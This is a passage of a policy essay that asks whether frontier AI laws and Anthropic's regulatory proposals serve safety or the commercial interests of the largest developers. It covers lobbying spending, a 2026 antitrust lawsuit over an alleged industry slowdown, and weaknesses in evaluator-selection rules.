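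Anthropic had more to gain from SB 53, which mostly made its existing practices compulsory. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it warned that without a law, laboratories might have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The law therefore served Anthropic's commercial interests by stopping its rivals among the large laboratories from saving money by doing less on safety and disclosure.

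In 2026 Anthropic moved from advocating transparency rules to advocating binding tests. In a June essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change by comparing frontier models to aircraft. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork. He says Anthropic's own voluntary policy had this problem, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic still asked for costly rules only after it had become one of the richest developers.

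*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November. Under its proposals, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block the training and internal use of a dangerous model as well as its sale. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and another law would moderate the pace of the whole industry.

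These rules would be expensive for Anthropic itself. The company has already adopted a 14-day wait of this kind and postponed training its next model from November to January. At the earlier illustration's figure of about $230 million per month of delay for a frontier developer, two months would cost about $460 million. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know whether the model was ready to train.

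Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei first proposed slowing down. Whether a limit on the pace of AI development protects the leader depends on whom it slows. If a law halves everyone's pace, a rival three months behind needs six months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader keeps the best model for longer. If the law slows only models beyond today's frontier, the rival still reaches that position in three months and the leader's advantage shrinks. Amodei's waiting period seems closer to the second kind, but an industry-wide limit could be either.

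Amodei's proposals on China fit Salop and Scheffman's condition best. He wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation. These measures would cost Anthropic little and would raise the costs of Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models compete with it. There is also a serious safety argument for them, because attackers already use such models. Anthropic therefore has both commercial and safety reasons to support the measures, so its support is little evidence of whether they are good policy.

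The draft bill that leaked in October is the strongest evidence against Anthropic's account of itself. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could also pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, notes that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

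These weaknesses would help every covered developer without hurting start-ups, so they support the accusation of weak rules much more than the accusation of entrenchment. Hashim thinks the bill is the work of a company protecting itself after the government targeted it, which is believable given the export letter of June 2026. He also thinks the draft's provisions on security and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. A month later, Amodei asked for evaluators that the government runs or licenses.

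### Lobbying in the name of start-ups

The investment firm a16z campaigns against frontier AI laws on behalf of "Little Tech", but the three American state laws cover almost no start-ups. Cesar Fernandez, who manages Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine" a start-up with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach that level. The campaign may therefore protect a few fast-growing companies, but most of the firms it would free from the laws' duties are already large. a16z has also invested in some of these large firms, including OpenAI and xAI.

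New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten into its current, milder form after lobbying by the technology industry. The original penalties had never threatened a seven-person company, so the largest developers were the ones who benefited from the milder penalties.

a16z can fairly reply that thresholds may fall, that later laws may copy the duties without the exemptions, and that some state laws, such as California's AB 2013, do reach very small firms. These are good reasons to demand clear limits in a frontier law. They are weak reasons to oppose a law that already has them.

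Both sides have spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI laws. It chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, as its first target. In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

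Those early sums come to at least $165 million against strict state laws and $20 million from Anthropic for safeguards, although Public First Action also has other donors. Most of the money opposed strict rules, which would be odd if the leading companies expected those rules to protect them. But the totals don't show what the money achieved, since a candidate may win or lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

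### What research on capture has found

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

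The interviews support the second accusation more than the first, but they record the impressions of 17 people, mostly formed before any of the American frontier laws existed. The counts measure how often experts mentioned a kind of influence, not how much it changed any law.

Later work suggests the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Regulatory capture would produce this pattern, but so would caution, since legislators who don't know which safety tests work may sensibly start by requiring what companies already do.

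Abiri, a law professor, disputes the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He argues that a lead gained this way would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He thinks the claim survives because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. His criticism is persuasive, but he doesn't measure how much lobbying helped spread the claim.

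### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies can also limit competition without regulation, by agreeing among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Anthropic's Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and the heads of the other three publicly agreed. They say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

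A joint slowdown could save the companies a lot of money. Suppose four developers each train a $2 billion model every six months. If one switches to a single model a year, it saves $2 billion a year but loses customers to rivals with newer models. If all four switch together, each saves the same amount, and its customers have no better model to switch to.

A joint slowdown might also be the safest option, for the same reason. Amodei argues that a single company can put the public at risk by defecting. The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The two men disagree about whether competitors should decide the pace among themselves.

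The public evidence for an agreement looks weak. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint about similar behaviour by competitors must include facts that suggest an actual agreement. Executives who praise an essay on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But the statement asked for government support, and the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965, in a case about the coal wages described earlier, that competitors may lobby the government together even if they hope to hurt their rivals.

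Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Politicians were hostile to the idea. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. David Sacks accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told them to slow down on their own if they wanted to, which the plaintiffs would also allow. Following that advice would be legally safe, but it wouldn't address the reason the companies gave for wanting to act together.

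### Five checks for a self-serving proposal

Outsiders can't directly observe a company's motives, so the table applies five checks to the text of SB 53 and of Anthropic's June 2026 framework.

| Check | SB 53 | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind its sponsor? | Yes, mostly to what Anthropic already did | Yes, with new costs and possible blocking |
| Who sits just below the line? | Frontier developers with up to $500 million in revenue, who owe light duties | Developers below both financial thresholds, who owe nothing |
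| Does compliance bring immunity from lawsuits? | No | No |
| Who sets the tests? | The developer | The developer, with an independent evaluator's review |
| Does it let competitors coordinate? | No | Yes, on security and threats |

A company's support for a rule it already follows shows very little about its motives, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity. Its support for the framework is stronger evidence, because the framework would require an outside review of the company's risk reports and penalties that rise with worldwide revenue. But the framework lists several options for powers to block a model, and the leaked draft includes some of the weakest.

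A sponsor of regulation may want to keep firms just below the regulatory threshold from crossing it. If full compliance cost $25 million a year, a company with $600 million in AI revenue would pay 4.2% of it, while one with $50 billion would pay 0.05%. This meets Salop and Scheffman's condition. The fear that regulation will entrench large companies is therefore reasonable for a challenger that has just crossed the threshold, but mostly unfounded for start-ups. Phasing in the most expensive duties would reduce the problem, but a dangerous model should still undergo full testing.

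Immunity from liability can be worth more to a large company than any barrier to entry. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. Sacks accused the AI companies of wanting an approval process that would likewise replace product liability. Anthropic explicitly rejects this in its framework, saying that compliance should not confer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place. By contrast, Hashim says the leaked draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, although that is narrower than protection from claims for damages.

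Letting a developer choose its evaluator can make a strict test ineffective. Suppose each of five evaluators has an independent 70% chance of finding a dangerous fault. If the government picks one at random, the chance of finding the fault is 70%. If the developer can get a preliminary opinion from all five and then hire one that found nothing, the fault stays hidden unless all five find it, which has only a 17% chance (0.7⁵). Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping". It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones, and that an industry fund or the government pay them. These are good remedies, but Anthropic only says that governments could adopt them. A law that made them compulsory would be much harder to exploit. SB 53 does not require an outside evaluator.

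The framework proposes antitrust exemptions so that companies can share intelligence about biological and similar threats. It also proposes legal protection for developers who exchange research on defences, ways around safeguards, and methods of vetting users. Neither measure lets companies agree on prices or on the pace of development. The November essay does call for controlling the pace, but through legislation, which the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit say they would accept.

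Even narrow sharing could hurt a small firm. Suppose one developer suspects a start-up of distilling its model and warns the others, as the framework would encourage. If they all cut the start-up off, it loses access to every leading model within a day, perhaps over a mistaken suspicion. A law that allows such warnings could require companies to send a copy of each one to a regulator, decide separately whether to act, and give the customer a quick way to appeal.
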